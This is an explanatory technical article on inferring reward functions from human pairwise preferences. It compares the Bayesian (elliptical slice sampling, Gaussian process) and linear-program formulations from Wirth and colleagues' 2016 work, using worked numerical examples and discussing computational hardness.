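# Bayesian and linear-program methods for inferring rewards from preferences, and what they cost to compute

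## Inferring a utility function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning uses a person's choices between pairs of behaviours to infer a numerical score that ranks behaviours as that person would. It developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Someone has to specify that reward, which is hard for many tasks. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, so it gets the same reward for covering the dirt as for removing it. Asking a person which of two recorded runs was better avoids having to specify a number. Developers of large language models also use this method when they collect human judgments on pairs of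 responses and fit a reward model to them.

The answer to a single comparison carries little information, and many different scoring functions will fit any given set of answers. Bayesian methods compute a probability distribution over the scoring functions that might be right. Linear-program methods solve an easier optimisation problem that returns one scoring function but doesn't measure how uncertain that function is. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) builds both into the same learning system and compares them. Both methods start from the same few definitions.

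### Trajectories, features and the preference difference

A trajectory τ is a recorded sequence of states and actions, for instance a robot's position and speed at every instant together with the commands to its motors. For a language model, a response to a prompt plays this part. There are far too many possible trajectories to learn a separate score for each, so the designer describes every trajectory by a feature vector ψ(τ), a list of D numbers. In the 2016 paper these come from features φ(s) of the single states along the way:

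ψ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The utility function, the learned score of a trajectory, is a weighted sum of the features:

U(τ) = w · ψ(τ) = w₁ψ₁(τ) + … + w_D ψ_D(τ)

The weight vector w is the only unknown. Since ψ is a sum over steps, the same w also gives a reward for each state, r(s) = w · φ(s), which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. The person judges whole runs and never has to say which moment made the difference. This assumes that the person's judgment of a run adds up over its steps. If someone dislikes a run because it is repetitive, a sum of state rewards can capture that only if the state includes some record of what came before.

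Now suppose the person prefers one trajectory to another. Write x for the feature vector of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. The preference difference is

d(w) = w · x

which is the utility of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. It is positive when w agrees with the person.

A small example with two features makes this concrete. In the first comparison the person prefers a run with features (7, 2) to a run with features (2, 1). In the second, the person prefers (3, 1.5) to (4, 1). The feature differences are

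x₁ = (5, 1) and x₂ = (−1, 0.5)

and these are all that matters, since the original feature values drop out. Take w = (0.4, 1). Then d₁ = 5 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 3, and d₂ = −1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. Both are positive, so this w agrees with both answers, the second one only just.

### The Bradley-Terry model

People make mistakes and change their minds, especially when two options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the utility difference:

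P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

A utility difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the true w in the example were (0.4, 1), the first answer would have been fairly predictable and the second nearly random, with a probability of 52%.

Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952. It gives each item a positive "worth", and the probability that A beats B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Setting utility equal to the logarithm of worth gives the formula above. *Paired Comparisons*, a later review by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sports as the model's main areas of use. The *Bradley Terry model* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits Springall with the linear version, in which the logarithm of worth, and therefore utility, is a linear function of measured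 variables.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects derivations that give reasons to choose the logistic function over other S-shaped curves. In one, the model maximises a measure of simplicity under plausible constraints. These derivations make the model seem natural, but they aren't evidence that human errors follow it. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a Gaussian curve instead. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) analyse a setting that includes both models as special cases.

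Both models also assume that a single number per trajectory is enough. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) point out that people sometimes cannot compare two options, for example because one is safer and the other faster. A single utility cannot represent "neither better, nor worse, nor equal". That takes several utilities, and finding the smallest number needed is computationally hard. Most methods, including both of the 2016 ones, do not model incomparable options.

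### How comparisons differ from demonstrations

An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from how a person or an existing controller performs the task. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the expert maximises a linear combination of known features, and gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down.

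Learning from demonstrations uses mathematics close to that of learning from comparisons. If the expert is optimal, its policy (its rule for choosing actions) must have at least as high a value as any other policy. With linear utilities, this gives linear inequalities on w, one for each alternative policy. A demonstration therefore amounts to many implicit preferences for the expert's run over everything it could have done instead, while a comparison is one explicit preference between two runs that both exist.

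An implicit preference involves the average features an alternative policy would produce, and computing those takes a model of the environment or many fresh trials. For an explicit comparison, both runs are already recorded, so one only has to add up their features. Explicit comparisons also don't require anyone who can do the task. A person who could never fly a helicopter can still tell a smooth flight from a jerky one. And because the learning system generates the runs itself, it can keep requesting comparisons of new behaviour, including behaviour better than any demonstrator could manage. Lima and co-authors (2006) had already proposed a variant in which an evaluator ranks behaviours and nobody demonstrates the desired one.

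A comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a good demonstration can yield many. But demonstrations are ambiguous too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that inferring a reward from demonstrations is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data of various kinds. They found that trajectories from an optimal policy are more ambiguous than almost every other source they studied.

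### Why counting wrong preferences does not settle w

The obvious way to choose w is to minimize its 0-1 loss, the number of observed preferences with d(w) ≤ 0. A tie counts as a mistake, so w = 0 has the maximum loss and is ruled out.

In the example, w = (0.4, 1) has a loss of zero, but so does w = (−0.1, 1), which gives d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0.6. More of feature 1 raises utility under the first weight vector and lowers it under the second. Two systems that learned these utilities would push feature 1 in opposite directions whenever feature 2 was equal, even though both fit the data perfectly.

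Each comparison cuts the space of weight vectors in half along a plane through the origin and rules out one side. The version space is the set of all weight vectors w that remain after every comparison, and so agree with every observed preference. If it isn't empty, it is an open cone with its tip at the origin, so it contains weight vectors pointing in infinitely many directions. When there are fewer comparisons than features, w can also move freely in some directions without changing any preference difference. In one of their tasks, Wirth and colleagues used 700 features and about 40 comparisons, which leaves about 660 independent directions of this kind.

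The length of w is also undetermined, because multiplying w by any positive number leaves every sign, and therefore every count, unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that no amount of data from noiseless comparisons removes this ambiguity. It doesn't affect how behaviours are ranked, since w and 10w rank them all identically, but it matters when a model uses the size of utility differences. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, going from (0.4, 1) to (4, 10) raises the probability of the second answer in the example from 52% to 73%.

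Noise in people's answers can help determine the scale of the reward. If people err more often on close calls, we can infer how close a call was from how often they err. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the scale, provided the steepness of the logistic curve is known in advance. They also stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. A finite set of answers that some w fits perfectly does not determine the scale, because doubling that w raises the probability of every observed answer, so the likelihood keeps rising as w grows. Something other than the data must then limit w. The 2016 paper uses a prior distribution in the Bayesian formulation and a bound on each weight in the linear program.

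The weight vector (0.499, 1) fits both answers in the example, but d₂ is only 0.001, so a slight error in measuring a feature would reverse the second preference. Making all the weights larger doesn't reduce this sensitivity, because it stretches every difference by the same factor. The size of a margin is therefore only meaningful once the size of w is fixed. The 0-1 loss ignores margins and scores this vector the same as one that fits both answers comfortably, which is why most methods, including both of the 2016 formulations, reward larger preference differences as well as correct signs.

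How much the non-uniqueness matters depends on what the utility is for. Ge and colleagues distinguish predicting the person's answers to new comparisons from recovering the weights themselves. They fix the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Without noise, the number of comparisons needed to get the prediction error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ then grows only in proportion to (D + log(1/δ))/ε. But they show that for a large set of data distributions, no reasonable number of passively collected comparisons is enough to recover the weights, even when every answer is correct. For example, if the compared pairs rarely differ in some feature, the answers provide little information about its weight.

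A weight that the comparisons didn't test does no harm when the utility function is only used to predict more answers of the same sort. But a reinforcement learner searches for trajectories with high utility, and these may be unlike the ones the person compared. If it finds a way to change the feature with the untested weight a lot, that weight may determine its behavior. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weaker evidence that a utility function is correct than it seems.

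### When the count is hard to minimise

Finding a w that fits every preference is easy, if there is one. Since scale is free, one can replace the condition d > 0 by d ≥ 1 and look for a w with

w · x_k ≥ 1 for every comparison k

In the example, (0.4, 1) violates the second of these conditions, but (4, 10) satisfies both, with differences of 30 and 1. This is a linear feasibility problem, meaning a linear program with no objective to maximise, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. A fit always exists when no x_k is a linear combination of the others, which is typical when features outnumber comparisons. Such a model will therefore fit a person's mistakes as readily as their real preferences.

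When preferences conflict, no w can satisfy all of them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three feature differences add up to zero, so for any w the three utility differences do too, and they cannot all be positive. The best w satisfies two of the three preferences. In a large data set with many such conflicts, we have to choose which answers to give up.

Finding the weights w that satisfy the most preferences is equivalent to a geometric problem that Johnson and Preparata studied in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978): given points on a sphere, find the hemisphere that contains the most of them. The points are the feature differences, and w is the axis of the hemisphere. Johnson and Preparata proved the problem NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time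 method. For a fixed number of dimensions D, they gave an algorithm whose running time grows as n^(D−1) log n for n points, and recommended it for D up to about 4. With 25 features and 1,000 comparisons, n^(D−1) is 10^72.

No algorithm can probably do this much faster than the 1978 one. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, show that separating two sets of n points in d dimensions with the fewest errors takes time of about n^d, if a widely believed conjecture in computational geometry holds. Their separating planes may sit anywhere, but those for preferences must pass through the origin. This lowers the exponent by one, which brings the bound close to the 1978 algorithm's running time. Finding a plane that makes up to εn more errors than the minimum still takes time of about 1/ε^d. They also cite an earlier result by Guruswami and Raghavendra,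 who showed that it is NP-hard even to distinguish data that some plane classifies almost perfectly from data on which no plane does much better than chance.

All of this concerns the worst case, and real preference data may be easier to learn from. Ge and colleagues show that when the compared options are spread out smoothly enough that no thin slice of the space holds too many of them, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict the person's true preferences despite Bradley-Terry noise. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible when the pairs can come from anywhere, since all the pairs might be near-ties whose answers are close to coin flips.

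In practice, almost everyone replaces the count of mistakes with a loss that also measures by how much w is wrong. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues tabulates seven such losses and likelihoods. The negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, log(1 + exp(−d)), is convex in w, so gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, the w with the lowest loss may not make the fewest mistakes, because getting one preference wrong can reduce the total loss if it allows larger margins on the rest.

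### Three different things called "linear"

The word "linear" has three unrelated uses in this subject, and readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

Both 2016 formulations assume that the utility is linear in its features, U = w · ψ. This still allows many kinds of utility, because the features may be any functions of the state. With one feature for each state of a small grid, a linear utility can represent every assignment of rewards to states. For continuous states, Wirth and colleagues used radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on states the system had visited. The utility can then be nonlinear in the state while remaining linear in the features.

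A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The 2016 paper uses one because it replaces the 0-1 loss with a piecewise-linear function. This changes how the method scores candidate weight vectors, but not which utilities it can express. Wirth and colleagues use "linear approximation" to mean this change of loss, not a contrast between a linear utility and a richer Bayesian one.

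Other methods use a Gaussian to approximate the posterior, the probability distribution over w given the observed preferences. The Laplace approximation, for example, centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches its spread to the curvature there. Such methods are often described as "linear", either because the model is linear in its last layer of features or because the method replaces a neural network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights. They are still Bayesian, because they return a distribution over w, though a simplified one, whereas a linear program returns a single point.

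## The Bayesian formulation and its distribution over utilities

The two answers in the example leave a cone of possible weight vectors, some of which reward feature 1 while others penalise it. If a method returns a single vector, its output doesn't show whether the data supported the sign of the weight on feature 1 or the algorithm chose it arbitrarily. The Bayesian formulation gives every candidate vector a probability.

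The case for keeping a distribution over utilities is strongest when a reinforcement learner will optimise the utility, because the trajectory it finds may score highly because of a weight that no comparison tested. A point estimate gives that weight a single number and doesn't show that it is less certain than the well-tested weights. In the posterior, the untested weight is as spread out as it was before the first question, so a designer can see that the high score rests on a guess, and can ask the person another question or choose a safer behaviour.

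Decision theory also offers a general argument for the Bayesian formulation. If the prior and the model of human error are correct, choosing the behaviour with the highest expected utility under the posterior does at least as well on average as any other way of using the same answers. Most of the difficulty is in getting the prior and the error model right, and in doing the computation.

### Prior times likelihood

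Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a weight vector after the answers:

P(w | answers) = P(answers | w) × P(w) / P(answers)

The prior P(w) is how plausible each w was before anyone answered a question. The likelihood P(answers | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would give exactly these answers. The denominator is the same for every w and only rescales the result, so most papers leave it out:

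posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, assumes that, given w, each answer depends only on the current pair of trajectories. The likelihood is then easy to compute because it is a product with one factor per answer. Someone who gets tired, or who tries to stay consistent with earlier answers, violates this assumption. When it holds, the posterior after ten answers is the prior for the eleventh. Bıyık also includes demonstrations by giving each demonstrated trajectory τ a factor proportional to exp(βU(τ)), where a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator, and using the resulting distribution as the prior for the comparisons.

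With a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, the vector (0.4, 1) gives the two answers in the example a probability of 0.953 × 0.525 = 0.50, and (−0.1, 1) gives them 0.622 × 0.646 = 0.40. The prior slightly favours the second vector because it is shorter. The posterior density is therefore only 1.15 times as high at the first vector as at the second, so these answers barely help to decide between the two. Even (1, 0), which contradicts the second answer, has 58% of the posterior density of (0.4, 1).

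Comparing the posterior density at two points is easy because the missing denominator cancels. Finding the probability that a weight is positive is harder, because it requires integrating the density over the whole space. With 25 features, a grid of only ten values per weight has 10^25 points. The integral also has no convenient formula, so Bayesian methods draw random samples from the posterior or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

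### The 2016 prior and likelihood

Wirth and colleagues use the prior N(0, σ²I), under which the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They chose the same σ for every weight to limit the number of settings. The prior favours no direction of w, and it makes very long weight vectors improbable, which stops w from growing without bound when a perfect fit is possible.

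Their likelihood for n preferences, with preference differences d₁ to dₙ, is

P(answers | w) = ∏ₖ [ (n−1)/n · 1(dₖ > 0) + 1/n · 1/(1 + exp(−m dₖ)) ]

The expression 1(dₖ > 0) is 1 if w agrees with preference k and 0 otherwise. The product of this term alone over all preferences would rule out any w that disagrees with even one of them. The other term is a sigmoid of steepness m, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the preference difference grows, and so favours wide margins.

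The weights (n−1)/n and 1/n give the number of satisfied preferences priority over their margins. If w satisfies a preference, the sigmoid is between ½ and 1, so the factor is between 1 − 1/(2n) and 1. If w violates it, the factor is at most 1/(2n). With 25 preferences, the factor is at least 0.98 for a satisfied preference and at most 0.02 for a violated one. If a change in w satisfies one more preference, that preference's factor grows at least (2n − 1)-fold, or 49-fold here. In the worst case, the change also shrinks the margins of all the other satisfied preferences from very large to almost zero, but this lowers the likelihood by less than 40%, whatever n is. Satisfying another preference therefore always raises the likelihood more than widening the margins of those already satisfied. Wirth and colleagues point out that giving the sigmoid a larger weight would introduce a trade-off between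 satisfying more preferences and widening margins.

The guarantee doesn't extend to preferences that w gets wrong. Their factors can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the sigmoid approaches zero as the error grows. With ten preferences and m = 1, a weight vector that gets one preference wrong by 10 is hundreds of times less likely than one that gets two preferences wrong by 0.1 each. So when preferences conflict, the weight vector with the highest likelihood isn't always the one with the lowest 0-1 loss.

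The formula is an odd model of human error. The factors for an answer and its opposite add up to 1, so each can count as the probability of that answer. The probability of a mistake is then at most 1/(2n), even when the two trajectories have nearly equal utility. This limit falls from 25% with two answers in the data set to 2% with 25, though people don't become more reliable just because they answer more questions. The method also can't update the posterior one answer at a time, since each new answer changes n in every factor. The formula makes more sense as a way to turn the 0-1 loss into a distribution one can sample from. The preferences in the 2016 experiments came from comparing true total rewards, and Wirth and colleagues left the analysis of noisy preferences to future work.

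They tuned σ and m by hand, but only the product mσ affects which directions of w are probable, and therefore how behaviours are ranked. Doubling σ makes all the weight vectors twice as long, and halving m cancels the effect on the likelihood.

### Elliptical slice sampling

To sample from this posterior, Wirth and colleagues used a method from *Elliptical slice sampling* by Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010). It belongs to the family of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, which build a long chain of weight vectors, each a random modification of the previous one. The rule for the modifications is such that, in the long run, the chain visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. From the current w, with likelihood L(w), one update goes as follows:

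1. Draw a random vector ν from the prior. Together, w and ν define an ellipse around the origin, made up of the points w cos θ + ν sin θ.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the threshold y = u × L(w).
3. Draw an angle θ uniformly between 0° and 360°. The range of allowed angles is from θ − 360° to θ, which includes 0°, the position of the current w.
4. Compute w′ = w cos θ + ν sin θ. If L(w′) > y, accept w′ as the next vector in the chain.
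5. Otherwise, shrink the range by moving one end to θ: the lower end if θ is negative, the upper end if it is positive. Draw a new θ from the smaller range and return to step 4.

Suppose the likelihood in the example is 1 for any w that fits both answers and 0 for any other. Let the current w be (0.4, 1) and the drawn ν be (1, −0.5). A first angle of 120° gives (0.67, −0.93), which contradicts the second preference. The next angle is drawn from the range between −240° and 120°. If it is −100°, the proposal is (−1.05, 0.32), which contradicts the first preference, and the range shrinks to between −100° and 120°. A third draw of −30° gives (−0.15, 1.12), which fits both answers and becomes the next vector in the chain, so feature 1's weight has changed sign in a single update.

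The acceptance test in step 4 uses only the likelihood, because the ellipse already accounts for the prior. If w and ν are independent draws from the same Gaussian with mean zero, then w cos θ + ν sin θ has the same distribution for any fixed θ, since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The random threshold sometimes lets the chain move to a vector with lower likelihood. For example, a proposal with half the current likelihood passes with probability one half. The shrinking must eventually succeed, because the range always contains 0°, where the proposal is the current w, and the likelihood of the current w is above the threshold.

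Murray and colleagues prove that the chain's long-run distribution is the posterior. The method has no step size to tune and needs no gradients, so it suits the 2016 likelihood, which jumps wherever a preference difference crosses zero. In tests on three kinds of Gaussian model, the method performed about as well as the best-tuned version of an older sampler.

They also warn that no algorithm samples well from every distribution. Theirs is best suited to problems with a strong prior and a relatively weak likelihood. The 2016 task, with 700 features and about 40 comparisons, partly fits this description because the likelihood has no effect in about 660 directions. In the remaining directions, the region that fits the answers can be a narrow cone that most of the ellipse misses. If so, the chain moves in small steps and successive samples are very similar. Wirth and colleagues discarded the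 first 100,000 samples, which might still depend on the starting point, and kept the next 100,000.

### The example without noise

In the example, the posterior has an exact solution if the person never makes mistakes. As the steepness m grows without limit, the sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1, so the whole likelihood is 1 inside the version space and 0 outside. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the version space.

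The first answer requires 5w₁ + w₂ > 0, and the second requires w₂ > 2w₁. Measured as an angle from the w₁ axis, the direction of w must therefore lie in a cone between 63.4°, the direction (1, 2) set by the second condition, and 101.3°, the direction (−1, 5) set by the first. The prior makes all directions equally probable, so the posterior is uniform over these 37.9°. Feature 1 has a positive weight from 63.4° up to 90°, which is 26.6° of the 37.9°, so the posterior probability that its weight is positive is about 70%.

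Other probabilities follow from the posterior in the same way. The ratio w₁/w₂ is between −0.18 and 0.48 with 95% probability. If the first trajectory in a new pair has one more unit of feature 1 and 0.2 fewer units of feature 2, the person prefers it with 40% probability. If the two differ only in feature 2, the person is certain to prefer the one with more of it. With more features the geometry is not this simple, but one can estimate all of these quantities from posterior samples. The estimated probability that a weight is positive is the share of samples in which it is positive. If the model allows for noise, the estimated probability of the next answer is its probability under each sample, averaged over the samples.

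Samples also show how weights depend on each other. In the example, w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of 0.25. If two features always change by the same amount in the comparisons, the answers constrain only the sum of their weights, and the samples show a strong negative correlation between the two. Separate error bars for each weight would not show that the sum is well known.

The figure of 70% depends on the prior as well as on the answers. If feature 1 is measured in units ten times larger, its values are ten times smaller, and the feature differences become (0.5, 1) and (−0.1, 0.5). The cone then runs from 11.3° to 153.4°, and the probability of a positive weight falls to 55%. The person and the answers are the same, but the same prior now applies to the weight on a larger unit. A prior that allowed only non-negative weights would give 100%. This sensitivity is unavoidable with two answers.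 It largely disappears for a feature that many answers have tested, but the distribution over the weights of untested features still comes entirely from the prior.

The noise-free limit also does not show that, with few answers, the 2016 likelihood only weakly separates good vectors from bad ones. With n = 2, its two terms have equal weight. If the sigmoid is almost flat, each satisfied preference contributes a factor of about ¾ and each violated one about ¼. The cone is the most likely region, but it covers only about a tenth of all directions and contains just 28% of the posterior. A steeper sigmoid raises this share.

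### Getting one weight vector from many samples

A reinforcement learner needs one reward for each state, so Wirth and colleagues had to reduce their 100,000 samples to a single w. They tried both the posterior mean and the sample with the highest likelihood.

Utility is linear in w, so the average of w · ψ over the posterior equals μ · ψ, where μ is the posterior mean of w. Maximising μ · ψ therefore maximises expected utility, and a system that only maximises expected utility needs nothing else from the posterior. In the noise-free example, the mean is about (0.16, 1.22) × σ. It gives feature 1 a small positive weight, a compromise between the 70% of the posterior on one side and the 30% on the other. If there is no noise and some weight vectors fit every answer, the mean also fits every answer, because the version space is convex.

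The sample with the highest likelihood has no such guarantee about expected utility, and it differs from the mean in the directions that no comparison tested. The likelihood doesn't depend on w in these directions, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The mean of many samples is close to zero there, so the learner ignores these directions, but any single sample has random values in them. In the task with 700 features, these values would account for about 94% of the squared length of a typical sample. A learner that uses the single sample then optimises a largely random utility, which might mislead it or make it try behaviour it would otherwise have missed.

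The mean also has a weakness when the answers conflict. In the earlier example, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the three feature differences have equal length and point 120° apart, the 2016 posterior has three wedges in which w satisfies two of the preferences, separated by three wedges in which it satisfies only one. By symmetry, the mean is exactly zero, and a zero utility violates all three preferences by the 0-1 count. The highest-likelihood sample satisfies two of them. Whether that is better depends on why the answers conflict. If the person is indifferent, zero is the right answer, but if one answer was a mistake, the sample has at least a chance of being right.

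### Bradley-Terry likelihoods and log-concave posteriors

Most later Bayesian work in robotics uses the Bradley-Terry probability as the likelihood, so each answer contributes a factor 1/(1 + exp(−d)). In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned utilities for simulated driving from comparisons that their system generated. They used a log-concave distribution over a continuous space of weight vectors.

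In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) restrict the prior to weight vectors of length at most 1, because the answers don't determine the length of w. They sample with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, an MCMC method that proposes a random step, accepts it with a probability that depends on how the posterior density changes, and adjusts the shape of its steps to the samples so far. To speed this up, they replace the logistic factor with min(1, exp(d)), which equals 1 for any preference that w satisfies and falls off exponentially for the others. The replacement is at most twice the logistic value, and the ratio is largest when d is near zero.

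With the replacement, wider margins don't increase the likelihood. Any weight vectors that fit all the answers have the same likelihood, as in the noise-free limit, but outside that region the likelihood decreases gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. Because the length of w is bounded, the preference difference can't exceed the length of the vector x of feature differences. If that length is 1, the logistic model can never predict an answer with more than 73% confidence. The scale of the features therefore determines how much noise the model assumes, and the designer has to account for this when choosing it.

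The following values are a single answer's contribution to the likelihood in each case, with n = 25 and m = 1 for the 2016 mixture.

| Preference difference d | Bradley-Terry | min(1, exp(d)) | 2016 mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.905 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.998 |

Going from d = −0.1 to d = 0.1 hardly changes the Bradley-Terry factor, but it multiplies the 2016 factor by about 50. This jump determines the shape of the whole posterior. A function is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. The logistic function and the Gaussian prior are both log-concave, and so is any product of log-concave functions. With a Gaussian prior, the Bradley-Terry posterior therefore has exactly one peak. The 2016 posterior isn't log-concave, because a log-concave function that is positive everywhere cannot jump.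 It can have several separate regions of high probability, like the three wedges in the case of A, B and C, where the Bradley-Terry posterior has its only peak at zero. A sampler may take a long time to get from one region to another, and no single bell-shaped distribution describes them all.

The 2016 mixture stays closer to the original aim of minimizing the number of mistakes, and it keeps some of the difficulty of that problem. The Bradley-Terry likelihood doesn't strictly count mistakes, but it gives a well-behaved posterior. This likelihood is also a more believable model of human error, since it allows for many mistakes on close calls and few on easy ones.

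The choice of curve matters most for answers that look badly wrong. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox for tuning robots to a person's preferences, softens a noise-free likelihood of 1 or 0 with either a logistic or a Gaussian curve. The paper reports that the logistic curve worked better and attributes this to its heavier tail. If an answer contradicts w by five units of noise, the logistic model gives it a probability of 0.7%. The Gaussian model gives it about 3 in 10 million, so one careless answer can outweigh many careful ones.

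All of these posteriors are conditional on the features. If no combination of the features describes what a person wants, more answers still make the posterior narrower, but it concentrates on the w that fits least badly. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) looked for this problem in a driving simulation with 15 licensed drivers. The study started with four hand-made features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. Each driver answered 100 questions, which the system used to learn a posterior over the four weights, and then 75 more as a test. Adding a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned from the same driver's answers, improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whom the hand-made features already predicted best. Katz and colleagues trained the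 network and the final weights by gradient descent, so the improved utility was a point estimate. They used the distribution over w to choose the questions and set the starting values.

### Gaussian processes

A posterior over all the parameters of a neural network could remove the dependence on hand-made features, but Bıyık notes in the dissertation that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, which in practice restricts it to simple functions. A Gaussian process is another way to avoid hand-made features. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel specifies the covariance between the values at any two inputs.

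The 2016 prior is already a Gaussian process. If w has the distribution N(0, σ²I), the utilities w · ψ and w · ψ′ of two trajectories have covariance σ² ψ · ψ′, and this kernel produces only linear functions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, instead use a kernel based on exp(−θ‖ψ − ψ′‖²), where θ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Trajectories with similar features then have similar utilities, but utility can vary with the features in any smooth pattern. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to every utility would not affect them. To fix this constant, they set the utility of one arbitrary feature vector to zero and adjust the kernel to match.

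A comparison shifts the distribution towards functions that are higher at the preferred trajectory and lower at the rejected one, and the kernel spreads the change to similar trajectories. For human error, Bıyık and colleagues use the Gaussian curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The resulting posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so they use a Laplace approximation to turn it back into one. For any two trajectories A and B, the approximation gives average utilities μ_A and μ_B and the variance g of their utility difference. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

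Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + g) )

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve and s is the noise in the person's judgment of each trajectory. If μ_A − μ_B = 1, 2s² = 1 and the utilities are known exactly, the prediction is 84%. With g = 3, it is 69%. Uncertainty about the utility thus pulls predictions towards 50%, which a point estimate cannot do.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, compared this model with a linear one in three simulations. The Gaussian process predicted answers better when the simulated person's true utility was a quadratic polynomial, but the linear model learned faster when it was linear. With a linear utility, the Gaussian process caught up in the driving task, which has four features, and in a throwing task with two, but it was still behind after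 200 comparisons in a swimming task with ten.

They also had ten people teach a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person secretly assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot learned a utity from the speed and angle of its shots. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of a person's answers to new questions and the linear model predicted 62%. A Gaussian process trained on 15 random comparisons also reached only 62%, so the flexible model needed well-chosen questions to do better on this measure. These accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the resulting shots 6.9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear model. The linear model was bound to do badly at this task, because a linear function of speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the allowed range and so can never favour a target in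 the middle. The study is good evidence that a flexible utility can be worth having, but both models were Bayesian, so it doesn't test whether a distribution is better than a point estimate.

Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process is flexible, but they assume a small number of features because the computation becomes heavy as that number grows. They also have to invert a matrix that gains two rows and two columns with every comparison, which takes too much computation for large data sets. Someone still has to design the features, since the full trajectory usually has too many dimensions to serve as the input. Tucker and colleagues, who also use a Gaussian process, face a similar limit. They infer a utility for each combination of robot settings, and six settings of ten values each would give a million combinations, so for larger problems they restrict the calculation to a subset.

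Unlike the linear utility, a nonlinear function of a whole trajectory's features also generally can't be split into a reward for each state. It can rank complete trajectories, but it doesn't provide the step-by-step rewards that most reinforcement learning algorithms use.

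## The linear-program formulation and its single answer

The second formulation in the 2016 paper computes a single weight vector, w, instead of a posterior. Its objective is piecewise linear, so finding w is a linear program (LP) that a standard solver can solve exactly.

### Why solve an easier problem exactly

A Markov chain approximates the solution to the original problem, and it's hard to know when the chain has run long enough. If the learned behaviour is poor, the cause could be too few samples, a bad prior, the wrong steepness or uninformative comparisons. An LP solver stops with a proof that no other weight vector has a higher objective value, so a poor result must come from the objective, the features or the answers.

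Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, make a similar case for learning rewards from demonstrations. Most existing methods search for a local optimum of a nonconvex problem and are not always guaranteed to converge. Zhu and colleagues worry about this most in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers infer the rewards behind an animal's behaviour and may base later analyses and experiments on the result.

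The LP also needs less tuning, since it has no prior width σ or steepness m. A system that just maximises expected utility would use only the posterior mean anyway, and because it re-estimates w after every new answer, later comparisons can correct a bad early estimate. Wirth and colleagues took their results on a small gridworld as a sign that solving an approximation exactly can be more useful than solving the real problem by sampling.

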